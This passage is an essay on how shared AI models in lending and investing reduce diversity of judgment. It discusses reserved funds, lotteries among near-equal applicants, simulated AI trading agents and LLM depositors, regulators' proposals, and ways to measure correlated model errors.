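Collecting different opinions achieves little if the model still makes every decision. A pension fund could reserve a tenth of its money for managers who do their own research, with a contract that limits their use of the model that runs the rest. A bank with $40 million to lend could let its officers lend 5% of it, just enough for the bracket maker's presses, against the model's advice. By Stein's argument, the officers will do the research only if they know that head office won't take this money back.

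There is some evidence that dividing money between managers can pay for itself. In a 2013 study of UK pension funds, David Blake and colleagues found that competition between several specialist managers improved performance, after allowing for fund size. But if the managers of the reserved tenth did as badly as the active funds in Unterberg's study have since 2009, a saver with $100,000 would lose about $180 a year.

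That is a noticeable cost for the nurse, and most of the benefit would go to other people. If the managers' research makes the chipmaker's share price more accurate, everyone who trades the shares gains. The trustees who look after her pension would also need to be patient. If they dismiss managers after three bad years, the remaining ones will soon learn to buy whatever the model buys.

### Lotteries among near-equals

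Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that organisations that use machine learning to allocate scarce resources should often choose partly at random. A model's ranking looks precise even where the model can hardly distinguish between candidates. If many organisations follow the same ranking, or one follows it every year, the people just below the cutoff miss out every time.

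Suppose a regional fund can lend to 10 firms a year, and the same 20 firms apply three years in a row. The model gives 10 of them a 91% chance of repaying and the other 10 an 89% chance.

| | Follow the ranking | Draw lots each year |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repayment | 91% | 90% |
| Expected defaults in 30 loans | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Firms that never get a loan | 10 | 2.5 on average |

Under the lottery, a firm has a one-in-two chance of getting a loan each year, so its chance of missing out three years in a row is one in eight. The lottery leads to one extra default in every 100 loans. If the fund loses $400,000 when a $1 million loan defaults, the lottery costs it an average of $4,000 per loan.

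And that assumes the ranking is right. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between repayment rates of 91% and 89%, the fund would need results from about 3,500 loans in each half. A fund that makes ten loans a year will never know whether the top ten were better. The lottery at least gives it repayment records from both halves, while the ranking would give it none from the lower half.

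A lottery adds no new knowledge to the decision itself, and it would not help the bracket maker if the model had wrongly placed it far below the line. The fund could also give low-scoring firms a small chance, but this would cost more because most of them probably deserve their scores.

Research funders have shown that lotteries are workable. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among eligible proposals for one type of grant since 2013, and the British Academy began doing so for small grants in 2022. It is much less clear whether the winners produce better research. Investors might also object to lotteries, since they would find it harder to forgive a manager who lost their money by choosing at random than one who followed a ranking.

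### Limiting the damage when agents act together

Kohli compared several remedies in an October 2026 simulation. AI agents held 5% of a market of 20 large US companies, and he measured how far they pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. He tested each remedy with the same share returns, clients and opinions as the version without it. The client figures below allow for risk and trading costs.

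| Measure | Change in the worst falls | Effect on clients, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% | +0.03% |
| Twice as much weight on clients' own circumstances | +6% | +0.41% |
| Strong random noise in opinions | +12% | −2.26% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% | +0.40% |
| Varying the settings of automatic selling rules | −52% | −0.02% |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading in a rush | −35% | 0.00% |
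| The last three together | −63% | +0.36% |

Making opinions more varied didn't reduce the falls, because the market-wide selling came from the agents' automatic rules. The combined remedy reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. The gain for clients was less robust, so Kohli concludes only that the remedy had no measurable cost.

Which adjustment works better depends on the agents' selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings reduced the falls by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced them by 19%. When they sold after a certain loss, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

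Kohli treats the market-wide selling and crowding into or out of particular shares as separate kinds of fragility. Crowding is closer to the concern about lost judgment. He writes that model diversity and personal advice both help reduce it, but his figures show only a small effect from model diversity. Among agents with strong opinions, ten equal providers reduced crowding by only about 5%, while more personal advice reduced it by 15%. Personal advice also made the market-wide falls 17% worse, apparently because crowding had concentrated some of the selling in the same shares. In the simulation, a sale four times as large moves a price only about twice as far, so extra selling does less damage to a share that other agents are already selling.

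The combined trading remedy reduced crowding by 24%, more than either attempt to vary the agents' opinions. But it did so by slowing and limiting trades, and the agents still preferred the same companies. If they all underrated small manufacturers, their money would leave those firms more gradually but end up in the same companies as it would have without the remedy.

Market rules can also help when every agent is identical. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put 15 LLM depositors, all running on the same model, in a simulated bank that would survive if they kept their money in. Across seven models, each tested separately, the bank failed in 77% of runs. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, it failed in 26%. In a similar test with eight lenders to one borrower, an unpaid agreement organised by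 the borrower worked best.

Both the bank and the borrower were sound by design, so staying was the right choice. If the depositors had all wrongly believed that a bad bank was good, a promise to stay would have kept their money in it. Such commitments protect investors from one another's panic, but they don't show whether the original investment was sensible.

### What authorities have done

In December 2025, Cecchetti and colleagues set out proposals for the scientific committee that advises the EU's systemic-risk board. They expect existing tools to be mostly sufficient after some adjustment. Banks might need more capital and cash because AI speeds things up, and exchanges might need to halt trading more often. Supervisors need more staff and computing power. They also suggest labels that tell customers when and how a financial product uses AI.

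One of their proposals, "skin-in-the-game" requirements, would make AI suppliers bear some of the consequences when things go wrong. This is close to Mises's argument about risking one's own wealth. A supplier that shared the losses on bad loans would have a stronger reason to test its lending model, but no particular reason to give different banks different judgments. It also still wouldn't lose anything when the model refused a good borrower.

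Cecchetti and colleagues write that dealing with the problem of uniform models may require changes beyond the current framework for regulating banks. The EU's systemic-risk authorities have no power over the AI companies, which aren't financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 "sound practices" in October 2026. Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices' for FS firms’ AI*, says financial institutions should consider them. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), four practices in the June draft covered how an institution governs its AI, and six covered how it manages risks when developing and using a system. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft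 as an international standard or design it for the risks of the most advanced models.

Every bank could carefully document its model, test it and put someone in charge of it, and all the banks could still refuse exactly the same firms.

Authorities are paying more attention to how many institutions depend on the same suppliers. An FSB report of October 2025 examined how they could monitor this, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The ECB's November 2026 study also warns about shared providers. This dependence matters if a supplier breaks down, but the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how people will act. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that provider concentration did not help predict the worst market falls. An index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained about 56% of the differences.

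None of these three bodies appears to have set up a measure of how closely different firms' mistakes coincide. Cecchetti and colleagues come nearest because they want supervisors to monitor connections across the whole financial system. The FSB's practices apply to individual firms, and concern about shared providers leads mainly to counting suppliers.

### How a regulator could measure it

Ross and colleagues call for audits of how similar the models in a group are, alongside tests of each model. Kohli describes how to do this for trading without collecting individual trades. Each platform rescales its clients' trades so that a typical one has size 1, counts purchases as positive and sales as negative, and adds them up. The platforms then combine their totals in encrypted form, with a little random noise, so that the regulator sees only the overall sum.

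That sum is enough to estimate how many clients are effectively trading independently. If 1,000 clients each buy or sell one unit independently, most of their trades cancel out, and the net total is typically about 32. If they all make the same trade, it is 1,000. The effective number of independent traders is the number of clients squared, divided by the average squared total. If the total is typically 500, the 1,000 clients are equivalent to four independent traders.

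This measures similar trades rather than similar mistakes, and investors are sometimes right to trade alike. A regulator could instead send every bank the same 500 old loan applications, with the outcomes hidden, and compare which ones each bank's system gets wrong. The applications would need to include firms that some banks had refused and others had financed, or the test would miss the mistakes that matter most to the bracket maker. The test would also miss anything a loan officer might have learned from a visit.

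### Why investors won't pay for variety on their own

In the earlier calculation, a model was more accurate than any one of 1,000 investors, so each of them does better by switching to it. The share price is most accurate when about 220 of them switch. Once more than about 440 have switched, it is less accurate than before the model existed. Investors still have the same reason to switch beyond that point, because no single investor's choice has much effect on the price.

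This is a collective action problem. Everybody benefits from an accurate price, even people who contribute nothing to it, but whoever keeps an independent opinion bears the cost alone. Ross and colleagues point out that solving the problem may take coordination that no single user of AI can achieve. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find a similar problem in a theoretical model of cyberattacks on financial firms, where each firm spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to the others. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, conclude that authorities should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the risk. Their numbers are only illustrative, and Kohli disagrees about market-wide selling, finding that more providers made no difference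 to it.

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that the market for listed shares corrects some of the loss of diverse judgment itself. Lending has no such correction, because a bank that lends to a sound firm its rivals have refused gets nothing for showing them that their model was wrong.

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require extra capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently. Supervisors could also encourage variety by requiring extra capital from banks that rely on a model whose mistakes most of their competitors share. This requirement would have to depend on measured errors, because otherwise a bank could avoid it by licensing a second model and giving it almost no influence.

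### Does diversity mean using worse models?

One objection to a rule that spreads banks across several models is that one model is usually the best available, so the rule would push some banks to worse ones. Their customers would then suffer more mistakes so that the whole system could benefit.

How much this matters again depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Suppose the best model is typically off by $6 about a share's value and the second best by $7. If half the money follows each, the combined estimate has an error variance of 21.25 + 21r, where r is the correlation between their errors, compared with 36 for the best model alone. The mixture is more accurate when r is below about 0.70. The studies described earlier found correlations of about 0.48 between models' trading decisions and 0.68 and 0.77 between forecasts, so an even split could be more or less accurate than the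 best model alone. Giving the second-best model less weight can make the mixture more accurate than the best model at correlations up to about 0.86.

Suppose the bracket maker's three local banks all use the best model, which wrongly refuses 10% of sound firms, and one bank then has to switch to a model that refuses 14%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the share of sound firms that all three banks refuse falls from 10% to 1.4%. But if the second model also refuses 80% of the firms that the first one wrongly refused, the share falls only to 8%. That is a small improvement, and the bank that switched now turns away more sound firms and may also accept more unsound ones.

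The objection is much weaker against rules that require separate evidence rather than separate models. A bank can use the best available model and still pay an officer to visit the bracket maker and write down what she thinks before she sees the model's score. Each visit might cost the bank $1,000 in time and travel. That is 0.05% of a $2 million loan but 5% of a $20,000 loan to a café, a cost the bank is unlikely to recover.
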